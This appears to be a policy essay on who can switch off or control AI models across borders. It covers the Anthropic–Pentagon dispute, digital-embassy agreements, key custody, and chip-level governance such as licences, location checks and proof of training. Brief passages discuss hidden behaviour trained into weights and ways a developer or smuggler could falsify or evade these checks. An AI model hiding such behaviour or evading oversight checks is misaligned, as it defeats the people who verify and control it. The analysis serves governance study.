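The dispute began with a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of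 War, accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in the federal appeals court in Washington and the other in a trial court in San Francisco (Anthropic 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment, feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court in a filing that it had no visibility into a model the Pentagon had deployed and no "kill switch" for it, Axios reported.

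*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the San Francisco case, gives the fullest account of the facts. Anthropic's role was to provide the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After deployment, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, and the government did not dispute this. The deployed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it could not technically enforce its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

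By the summer the government had retreated from its claim of a back door and rested its case on whether Anthropic could be trusted. Its lawyers argued that the company could secretly shape a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy views. At the hearing in May they also warned of new restrictions in later contracts. Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the question of a kill switch. He pointed out that the Pentagon would need a new, totally different model within about three months. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

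The argument about hidden behaviour is serious in general, even if the evidence against Anthropic was thin. Attestation can't rule out such behaviour, because training may have left something unwelcome in the approved weights themselves. Even a customer that holds the machine, the weights and every key still depends on whoever trained the model. The trial court answered that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and had not explained why its own testing would miss a problem.

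On 27 August that court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had no sound basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude in its systems. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he deferred to the Secretary because weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. The two rulings concern different statutes,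 so both can stand. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering its options after the second ruling.

The appeals court's decision is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic could shut off a model after delivering it. A government can have legal grounds to drop a supplier it distrusts even if that supplier has no control over what it has already delivered.

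### Who held what

Anthropic could end access to Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but it could not stop a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network, because there it had handed over the model itself rather than just access to it.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Servers that Anthropic ran or rented | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Weights | Never left those servers | Anthropic delivered a copy |
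| Means of access | Accounts that Anthropic could close | The Pentagon decided who could use the model |
| New versions | Anthropic released them when it chose | Anthropic trained them, and the Pentagon tested and approved them |
| Power to stop the model at once | Anthropic, and so the US government | The Pentagon |

In June the US government needed only its authority over an American company. It did not seize a server, demand a key, or need to know where the servers were. When people reach a model through the developer's own service, the home state's power over the developer is enough to withdraw the model, and key custody adds nothing to that power.

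The table can't show whether custody of the keys mattered, because nothing public shows who held the decryption keys in either case, or whether any key had to come from outside once the Pentagon's copy was running. Control of the machines, the weights and the means of access also changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most. A developer that delivered an encrypted copy to a customer's own machine but kept the key would have the power to withdraw the model, which Anthropic lacked. Google's connected Gemini server, which sends a heartbeat signal to Google, already works much like this. Neither case involved a hostile host state, because the Pentagon's networks and Anthropic are subject to the same government.

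The Pentagon treated the mere possibility of a supplier's veto as intolerable, even though it is one of the most powerful customers a developer could have and could have sued or regulated Anthropic at home. A foreign government that has to accept a key service in state C has far less influence over the key holder and more reason to object.

### The European reaction

European politicians saw the June shutdown as a demonstration of American power over them. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left expressed alarm, and Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said the episode further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty.

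The fullest version of the case is *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published three days after the shutdown. It described the suspension as the moment when the kill switch became real. It saw the same pattern in the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council also interpreted the suspension as an effort to contain China and stop foreign laboratories from distilling American models. The letter's reference to military intelligence in China partly supports that reading, although both sides' accounts of the dispute centre on a jailbreak.

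In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, replies that the shutdown was a security dispute and was not aimed at Europe. The models also became unavailable in the United States. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everyone. When that failed, export control was the strongest tool immediately available. Export law applies to foreigners and gives the government no obvious way to ban Americans from using an American model at home. Other statutes would have been slower or a worse fit. Sanctions law, for instance, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.

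Christakis is more convincing on motive, because a government that wanted to disadvantage Europe would hardly have begun by asking for a shutdown that included its own citizens. He also concedes that the order treated the security team of a hospital in an allied country as a risk while doing nothing about an American criminal, and that it showed one government can withdraw a leading model from the whole world at short notice.

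That concession matters more than the motive to a state deciding whether to depend on a foreign model. The United States may have had no quarrel with Europe in June, but the legal theory it used would apply equally if it later had one. The Commerce Department has never disowned that theory, and in the letter that ended the episode it reserved the right to use it again.

The Council warned that hosting data and computing power on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations but would not prevent Washington from switching off an American service. That is correct for a service that needs the developer's continuing permission, whether through an account, a heartbeat or a key, but too pessimistic about a copy like the Pentagon's, which runs on the customer's machines without outside permission. A French ministry with such a copy could have kept using it through a shutdown like June's,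 even if American law forbade Anthropic to help. But the ministry would first have to persuade an American developer to provide the weights, and Washington might require an export licence. The ministry would also need to obtain each later model.

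## Digital embassies

A digital embassy is computing infrastructure in a host state that, by agreement or statute, falls wholly or partly under the law of the guest state that places its systems there. A government with a copy of a model on its own machines can keep using it through a foreign shutdown, but it can lose those machines to an invasion or a fire, and many governments cannot afford enough of them. Some therefore place systems in another country and ask that country not to interfere with them.

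The rule in *Lotus* allows for digital embassies, because a state may exercise power on foreign territory if a treaty permits it. The host state can grant immunity, which means promising to keep its own police and courts away from the machines. It can also let the guest state's courts give orders about what is on them, and help enforce those orders. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia provides immunity, while a Bahraini law lets foreign courts give such orders.

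### Estonia's room in Luxembourg

In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep copies of its most important registers abroad, and on 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg. The full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg leases Estonia dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the servers there.

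Estonia's server space in Luxembourg is inviolable, so Luxembourg's authorities may not search it, requisition it or seize it to satisfy a debt. The servers and software licences are immune from every form of legal process. Whatever Estonia stores there counts as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable.

No Luxembourg official may enter Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or other emergency that could endanger safety and requires immediate protective measures. According to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*, the servers' location was to stay secret.

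No clause in the agreement allocates the encryption keys, but it entitles Estonia to use any code or encryption in its official communications and to send them by diplomatic courier. In practice, Estonia manages encryption and access itself, according to the Tony Blair Institute's paper *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026).

Estonia's backup in Luxembourg is meant to survive an invasion. If the only key were in Tallinn, an invader could capture or destroy it, and a government in exile could not read its own registers. Estonia therefore needs a key outside its territory, preferably not in the same room as the backup. One of its ordinary embassies would be a sensible place.

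Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the servers and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, as might happen after an occupation, it must guard them like its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. Luxembourg might have to decide which of two rival governments qualified, but only the one with the key could read the data.

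International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's law, and no clause places the room under Estonian law. Estonia hardly needs such a clause, since it can already regulate its own officials and records abroad. It needed Luxembourg to refrain from using its own powers over the room. But the agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities, so an Estonian engineer who visited the servers and knew a password could still face a Luxembourg court, unless some other immunity applied.

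### Why the Vienna Convention did not apply

The agreement borrows heavily from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies. However, Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data centre was not legally an embassy and that the Convention did not apply. The agreement's preamble describes the Convention as "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems.

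Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* reports Kurbalija's objection that an embassy represents its state and negotiates for it, whereas a protected data vault does neither. He thinks the name misleads the public. The Vienna Convention does protect a diplomatic mission's archives wherever they are, but a national land register is hard to describe as the archives of a mission. Estonia could have tried that argument, but it would not have known whether it worked until someone tried to execute a search warrant.

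The treaty's rule on emergencies also differs from the Convention's. The 1961 Convention has no exception for fire, so firefighters need the head of mission's consent to enter an embassy. A separate 1963 convention lets the host assume consent to enter a consulate during a fire, and the Estonian treaty adopts this weaker protection.

Patrick Houtsch, who directed Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that the immunity was the innovative part. Estonia could have rented space in a public cloud, he said, but without the same guarantees. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, though the Tony Blair Institute describes it as more limited.

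### Bahrain's invitation to foreign courts

Bahrain adopted its law in 2018 without a treaty partner. The law, published in official English translation as the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), covers foreign companies as well as governments. A foreign customer's content in a designated Bahraini data centre is subject to the laws of the customer's home state and the exclusive jurisdiction of that state's courts and authorities.

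Those courts can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content. The provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. If the foreign court asks, Bahraini authorities must enforce a final order that can no longer be appealed. The decree therefore transfers the power to make rules and decide cases, and requires Bahrain to use its own enforcement power on the foreign court's behalf when asked. Luxembourg did not give Estonia comparable powers.

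In the four-state example, suppose B passes Bahrain's law and designates A. The developer from A stores its encrypted weights with a cloud provider in B, while the custodian in C holds the key. A's courts now have exclusive jurisdiction over the weights, because the law bases jurisdiction on where the customer, here the developer, is domiciled or established. C gets no authority from the key, and moving the key to another state would not change which courts have jurisdiction.

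In some respects, the decree gives less protection than the Estonian agreement. It applies to content but gives no immunity to the building or the servers, so Bahrain keeps its ordinary powers over both. Bahrain's cabinet also chooses which states and data centres qualify, and it can remove any of them by regulation. After a removal, the old rules apply for another 120 days, about a sixth of the notice Luxembourg must give Estonia.

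### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which combines a treaty model with a version of Bahrain's model. O'Connell (2025) notes in *KSA* that the term "AI" appears only in the draft's title. The draft defines three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, CMS (*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025) and Al Tamimi (*Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025).

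| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest government, for its own use | An approved operator | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| What Saudi Arabia must sign | A treaty with the guest | A treaty with the guest and an agreement with the operator | No treaty, but a Saudi authority must approve the provider |
| Whose law applies | The guest's | The guest's | The law of the customer's home state, for the customer's content |
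| Whose courts decide | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Exclusively those of the customer's home state |
| Immunity | Similar to an embassy's | Unclear | None |
| After termination | Protection lasts as long as the treaty provides | Same as for a private hub | Protection lasts at least 120 days |

As host, Saudi Arabia keeps more power than Luxembourg did. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities may "take action" if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could harm the Kingdom or another state, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The cabinet could terminate any of the three arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. A guest would therefore be most likely to lose its protection during a dispute with Saudi Arabia, which is the kind of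 event it wanted protection against.

The emergency powers are broader too. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* lists cybersecurity threats alongside fires and floods as grounds for entering a hub. A fire is usually visible to outsiders, but a guest may have no way to check a host's claim about a cyber threat. A capable AI model can itself be such a threat, so this ground for entry could matter more for model weights than for a land register.

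Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (January 2026) compared the Saudi draft with a new plan from Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia had still not enacted the draft by August, so no guest can rely on it yet, and the final text may differ.

### Can jurisdiction travel with a workload?

At Davos on 20 January 2026, the Abu Dhabi AI and technology group G42 (2026) announced a legal framework called Digital Embassies and a set of technical and policy controls called Greenshield. It compared sovereignty to "a flag that travels with a workload", meaning that a government's law would follow its data and AI systems from one data centre to another.

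Under Digital Embassies, the legal half, governments would agree on whose law applies to the guest's data and systems and what rights the guest has. G42's subsidiary Core42 runs Greenshield, the technical half, which controls identity and access, data handling, security and auditing. It is meant to apply the same rules wherever the work runs.

The technical controls could plausibly work in other countries. Software can refuse an unapproved user in Paris as easily as in Abu Dhabi, and attested hardware could give the guest some evidence that the right software is running. But Core42 operates the controls, and the announcement does not specify who would hold the encryption keys. If Core42 held them, the guest would depend on a company subject to United Arab Emirates (UAE) law.

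A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so a guest state's agreement with the UAE would create no immunity in France or the United States. Core42 advertises clusters in North America and Europe as well as the UAE, and the legal status of a workload moved from the UAE to one of the others would change unless the new host had also consented. G42 partly acknowledges this by limiting its claim to "agreed" environments, but it named no government that had signed.

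A ship's flag is a useful comparison because the flag state's law has a large role on the high seas, where no state has territorial sovereignty. In port, the coastal state also has power over the ship, and Turkey prosecuted an officer of the French ship *Lotus* after it reached Constantinople. A data centre on land is like a ship in port because it is always in some state's territory and subject to that state's power.

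### Who should hold the keys

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, published in May 2026, offers a framework for digital embassies as a basis for negotiation and leaves the binding terms to each agreement. One of its principles is that the guest should be allowed to use "end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys". A host or cloud company in the middle would then have no key of its own to read the data passing through.

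That principle is clear for messages and backups but harder to apply to a running model, which needs readable data and weights. The World Economic Forum recommends confidential computing for sensitive workloads. This is the right tool, but it has all the hardware weaknesses that *TEE.fail* and similar research exposed. The Forum also suggests logging every request for access by the host and having a joint commission review the records. Such logs would help with official requests, but a host that secretly opened a server would be unlikely to request access first.

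The Tony Blair Institute is firmer about custody and lists functions that a guest should never delegate to a host state or a provider: first cryptographic controls, then identity, access and auditing. This goes further than many sovereign clouds, where an outside company manages the keys by default.

This is good advice for the guest's own data, and Estonia already follows it. But the developer of a closed AI model usually keeps the weight key, as in a sovereign cloud. To fully meet the Institute's standard, the guest would need an open-weight model, a model of its own, or a developer willing to give up the key.

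The Institute partly recognises the problem. It sorts digital embassies into four tiers, from simple backup to access to AI and computing power. It warns that at the top tier, the host's legal guarantees may not protect the guest from embargoes or from the provider's decisions. Luxembourg can promise to keep its own police out of the embassy, but the United States can still give orders to an American provider.

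### When the host breaks its promise

Consent and keys protect a guest in different ways, and the difference is clearest when relations with the host worsen. The table assumes that the guest has an agreement like Estonia's and keeps the keys to its data out of the host's reach.

| What happens | What the agreement gives the guest | What the keys give the guest |
|---|---|---|
| A private creditor asks a court to seize the servers | A strong defence, because the servers are immune | The creditor could not read the disks, but could still take them |
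| The host's police copy the disks | A legal claim afterwards | The copy is unreadable |
| The host secretly opens a running server | A legal claim, if the guest finds out | Little protection if the host can defeat the hardware |
| The host cuts the power | A legal claim afterwards | No way to restart the servers |
| The host ends the agreement lawfully | 24 months to move | Data that stay unreadable to others during the move |

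The agreement works best while the host still respects its own courts. A Luxembourg judge would very likely reject the creditor's request to seize Estonia's servers, whereas encryption would keep the data secret but not prevent the seizure. Most threats to a data centre in a friendly country are probably ordinary legal claims like this one, so the agreement is worth having even though it could not stop a host determined to ignore it.

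If the host state stops honoring the agreement, the legal remedy is slow. Estonia could take Luxembourg to a three-member arbitration tribunal. If Luxembourg refused to appoint an arbitrator, Estonia would have to wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, and the hearing would come after that. However, a key service that requires regular renewal can stop a protected machine within minutes. Google's connected Gemini server, for example, stops after half an hour without contact.

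But stopping the machine helps only if the guest state mainly fears that the host state will use it. If the guest needs its tax system back, switching the machine off achieves nothing, and another copy in a third country helps more than either the treaty or the key.

Luxembourg's consent to the agreement also gives Estonia legal rights there. Encryption can't create those rights, though it makes some violations of them less rewarding. If Luxembourg's police broke in, Estonia could show that they had violated a specific promise, and other states could judge Luxembourg accordingly. If a guest had only encryption, the host could search the servers under its ordinary law without breaking any special promise.

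### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS confirmed direct hits on two sites in the UAE, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. The company expected a prolonged recovery because the damage was physical. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline, and that Iran confirmed it had aimed at Amazon's infrastructure. The attacks disrupted services that banks and government bodies relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again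 later that month.

Bahrain and the UAE are among the states that want to host other countries' systems. Bahrain's decree regulates what Bahraini authorities may do with foreign content, and Iran never agreed to it. A digital embassy there would have been no better protected from a drone than the servers around it. If a strike had wrecked the building, encryption would have kept the data secret but could not have kept the service running.

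A guest state may also become a target for its host's enemies. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a guest's enemies might likewise attack the host's territory, and that existing defence guarantees may not clearly cover a foreign state's servers.

The usual remedy is to spread copies across several countries. During the March disruption in Bahrain, AWS helped customers move their work to other regions. Such a move would keep a guest's systems running, but the guest would lose the protection of Bahrain's decree, which covers only data centres in Bahrain. The guest would need similar terms in place in the second country before the emergency.

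Files are also easier to spread across countries than AI models in use. Model weights can be copied to another country in hours, but moving the accelerators that run them takes longer. A country that lost its hosted AI capacity would need spare chips elsewhere, probably while other customers of the damaged site were seeking them too. The World Economic Forum suggests guaranteeing guests' access for fixed periods, so that they are not pushed out when the host's own demand surges.

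Ukraine's experience suggests that, at the start of a war, having copies of data abroad matters more than their legal status. Russia attacked Ukrainian government data centres early in its invasion, and Ukraine kept its digital services running by moving data abroad. According to the Tony Blair Institute, Ukraine relied largely on emergency help from technology companies and had made few legal arrangements beforehand. The Institute reasonably concludes that countries should prepare agreements in peacetime, though Ukraine's success also shows that a country with willing companies and friendly hosts can manage without a digital embassy for a while.

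### Sovereignty washing

The strikes also prompted a broader criticism. In *Data embassies*, Nighat (2026) of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru asks whether such arrangements are "sovereignty washing", in which a treaty makes dependence on foreign technology look like independence. Nighat notes that Saudi Arabia's plans rest on deals with American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Even Estonia's project had help from Microsoft and Dell EMC. Nighat worries that digital embassies will work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud.

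The Tony Blair Institute gives the best reply, although it does not mention Nighat. It argues that most countries cannot build everything themselves, and that trying to may leave them with weaker and less secure systems. A government that will depend on others anyway can at least choose its partners, keep its own keys and prepare a way out. Estonia, for example, never needed to be self-sufficient in servers, and its treaty with Luxembourg does not make it so.

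The reply works well for backups. If Dell stopped dealing with Estonia, Estonia could copy its encrypted registers onto another company's machines. It works less well for frontier AI, where a guest may depend on one country for both the chips and the model. If a Saudi hub ran a closed American model, Saudi Arabia could interrupt the service, and the United States still could too. Nighat's criticism is strongest in such cases, and a promise of "full sovereign control" such as G42's deserves the most suspicion.

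### Do these agreements cover model weights?

None of the three legal texts mentions model weights, but their wording is broad enough to cover weights in many cases. The Estonian agreement protects the "assets" that Estonia stores on its equipment. Bahrain's decree covers software, data and the "computational results" that a customer derives from the cloud service. If a foreign company trained a model in a designated Bahraini data centre, that phrase should cover the resulting weights, and the company's home courts would have jurisdiction over them. The Saudi draft covers software and data that customers store or process in a virtual hub.

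The harder case is a closed model that one party owns and another stores. Suppose Estonia put an American developer's weights on its servers in Luxembourg. Under the agreement, everything Estonia stores there counts as Estonian state archives. If Estonia later broke its contract and refused to delete the weights, the developer could not get a Luxembourg court to seize them, because the immunity that keeps out Luxembourg's police would also block the seizure.

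A developer would have good reason to keep the weight key in a digital embassy, even more than in an ordinary foreign data centre, where it could at least sue. The guest state's premises would then be legally protected, but the developer could still switch off the model inside. In Bahrain, the outcome could depend on who signed the cloud contract. The developer's home courts would control the weights if the developer was the customer, but a foreign ministry's courts would control them if the ministry was the customer and had transferred the weights to the cloud itself.

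An agreement meant for AI would have to state whether a developer's weights become part of the guest state's protected archives, who may withhold the key and for what reasons, and what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. The host state would probably also want a right to intervene if the model endangered people outside the digital embassy, and the guest would want someone other than the host to decide whether it did.

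## Chip makers' keys and authority over training runs

An agreement like Estonia's binds the host state but not the country whose companies designed the chips, state D in the four-state example. Every attestation that the custodian in C accepts depends on a key that D's chip maker created or certified. D may have even more influence over training, because there are no finished weights to lock yet and the chips are the main thing left to control.

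### Why every proof ends with the manufacturer

A distant custodian relies on the chip maker to confirm that a signed report comes from a real chip with working protections. Ansari (2026) cites RAND's description of NVIDIA's H100 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a study of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. According to that description, NVIDIA fuses keys into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU checks the signature on its firmware when it starts.

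Each of the maker's roles, at the factory and after the sale, gives its home state something to order.

| Maker's role | What D might order | Effect on the custodian in C |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying identity keys | Certify a key that is not inside a real chip | It may send the weight key to a machine with no protection |
| Signing firmware | Sign a version that leaks data | The machine passes, unless the custodian accepts only versions it has examined |
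| Publishing reference values | Remove a sound version or add a harmful one | A good machine fails, or a bad one passes |
| Running the verification service | Stop answering for machines in B | New releases stop, and running copies may stop at their next renewal |
| Revoking certificates | Revoke the chips in B | The same, unless the custodian ignores the revocation |

D can block a release of the weights by refusing to issue a certificate, which the custodian would notice at once. It can also corrupt a release by issuing a false certificate, which the custodian might never notice. This does more damage because nobody can recall leaked weights.

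### What the home state could lawfully order

If D is the United States, it has a strong legal basis for ordering a refusal. It can add the operator in B to the Entity List, after which NVIDIA would need a licence to send controlled firmware to that operator. An answer from the verification service is harder to classify, because the message "this chip is genuine" is not obviously software or technology. Sanctions would be a safer basis, because they can forbid an American company to provide almost any service to a listed person.

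The legal authority to order a chip maker to sign something harmful is much less certain. The closest American precedent is the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing the phone's passcode, because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request that year, and no appeals court settled the question. Intelligence agencies may have broader powers, but outsiders seldom see orders made under them.

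The custodian in C can partly protect itself. It can record the identity keys of approved chips on delivery, so that a fake chip with a newly certified key fails the check, and it can require firmware that its own engineers have examined. It can also keep copies of the maker's certificates and continue releasing keys if the online service stops responding. Ignoring a revocation is riskier, because the custodian may not know whether the maker revoked a chip under political pressure or because someone had stolen the chip's key.

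These precautions fail if the weakness was in the chip from the start. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one change at the design, packaging or manufacturing stage can spread through a whole production run.

### Independent verifiers, open designs and domestic chips

An independent verifier, which C could run itself, checks attestation reports without using the chip maker's online service. This removes D's quickest way to interrupt a release. But the verifier still checks signatures against the maker's root certificate, and it depends on the maker for reference values and notices of revoked chips.

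Open designs let outsiders inspect the root of trust before manufacture. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend two such designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for a processor that would enforce rules on AI chips. OpenTitan also lets buyers install their own keys for later software. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Thorough inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer would have to test a sample and trust the rest. Someone also has to give each chip its first identity.

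A state can also use domestic chips, but often only the design is domestic. According to Ansari, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the manufacture of advanced processors as of 2023. The most advanced factories also need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. If B designed a chip and TSMC manufactured it, B would no longer depend on NVIDIA's signing keys but would still depend on Taiwan for manufacturing.

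Domestic chips also make foreign custody harder. If B's own company makes the chips, the host state controls the root of trust, and C would have to rely on B's assurance that B's machine is safe. A Chinese host would be an example, since China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. An American custodian would have little reason to accept an attestation signed with a Chinese company's key, and a Chinese custodian has the same problem with NVIDIA's.

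### Training leaves nothing to lock

At the start of training, a model's weights are mostly random numbers that anyone can generate. They become valuable gradually, on machines the developer already controls, so no custodian can withhold a key to them.

The developer could create such a key voluntarily. Hardware failures often interrupt large runs, which then restart from a saved copy of the weights called a checkpoint. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If the developer trained inside TEEs and encrypted its checkpoints under a custodian's key, the custodian could probably stop the run within a day by refusing to decrypt the checkpoint needed for the next restart. But the developer's own software saves the checkpoints, so an unwilling developer would keep a readable copy.

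The main proposals for governing training therefore start with the chips. The table uses Ansari's ratings, which reflect the most advanced version of each idea publicly documented by April 2026.

| Proposal | What someone signs | What a regulator learns | What it can refuse | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring chip licence | Permission for a chip to run for a set time or amount of computing | Which chips seek renewal | The next licence | Needs research and development |
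| Location check | The chip's reply to a timed question | Roughly where the chip is | Further sales, or a licence if the chip needs one | Near-term in software |
| Attested workload | A report of what each chip loaded and perhaps how much it computed | What the cluster ran, without seeing the weights | Approval of the model or of later runs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Fingerprints of checkpoints and training records | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | Acceptance of the developer's account | Needs research and development |
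| Run approval | Permission to start or continue a particular run | The run's declared size and purpose | The run itself | Speculative |

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence resembles the short-term permission in the Weight Custody Manifest, except that it applies to the chip whatever the chip is running. A regulator signs a message that gives the chip an allowance. A circuit on the chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance and disables the chip when it reaches zero.

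Petrie's design, as Ansari describes it, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each protecting a piece of essential logic. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small could also resist side-channel attacks. RAND has described a gentler version, in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. But there is no working prototype of a licence that would withstand a hostile owner.

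Petrie would hardwire into the chip the public keys that check the licences. Whoever holds the matching private keys would then control the chip for its whole life, and a country that buys the chip could not substitute its own regulator. Which state may license a cluster in B would thus be decided when the chip is designed, probably in D.

### Location checks already in use

Location checks, which time a chip's replies to a distant server, are the most advanced of the five proposals. TechSpot quotes former engineer Tim Fist as saying that this timing would show which country a chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

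The largest recent test is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which runs on customers' servers and uses communication delays and other technical readings to estimate where GPUs are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It was optional until 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA made it compulsory for emerging cloud companies outside the United States. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

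This is good evidence that tracking works at scale when customers cooperate, but weaker evidence that it works against smugglers, who can disconnect the server. NVIDIA could still treat a missing response as a warning sign and refuse to sell that customer more chips. A thief who extracted a chip's identity key could avoid raising suspicion by having another machine answer from the permitted country.

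A location check also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. It can be used to control training only if the result triggers some action, as in "region locking", where a chip that cannot prove its location stops working.

### Evidence of what a cluster ran

Attested workloads would give a regulator evidence about the training itself. Each chip would report the software it loaded, and the training program could add a fingerprint of the data or a count of operations. A developer could then show that a run stayed below a limit, or that it carried out a required safety test, without revealing the weights.

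Ansari rates this as needing research mainly because the GPU protections the study reviewed did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs. Google's connected Gemini server, which has eight GPUs, suggests this limit is already easing for single machines. A frontier run may use a thousand times as many chips, and all of them would need the same protection.

Proof of training checks a training run after it has finished. In the original method, by Jia and colleagues, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks an interval, repeats the training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result is close enough to the next. If the developer falsified a fifth of the intervals, ten random checks would find at least one false interval about 89 per cent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. If only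 one interval in a hundred were false, ten checks would find one less than 10 per cent of the time.

A developer can also give an honest account of one run and hide another. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that firmware on each chip save fingerprints of the weights it is training. Inspectors would sample chips and ask the developer to match the chips' logs to a declared run. The developer would have to show its data and checkpoints to someone, so Shavit suggests repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari reports that secure and efficient versions of these protocols still require future research.

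### Approval by signature

Run approval goes further, because a regulator would have to sign before training could begin. The regulator would sign a description of the run, including the program, the number of chips and the total computation allowed. Most versions require several signatures, possibly from several governments.

Ansari found no prototype of run approval. The unsolved problems include who manages the keys and what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. Run approval also depends on attested workloads. Without them, a developer could get approval for a climate simulation and train a language model instead, since the signature would be valid either way. So run approval is not a separate option that a government could adopt first.

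### Ten thousand chips and a weekly signature

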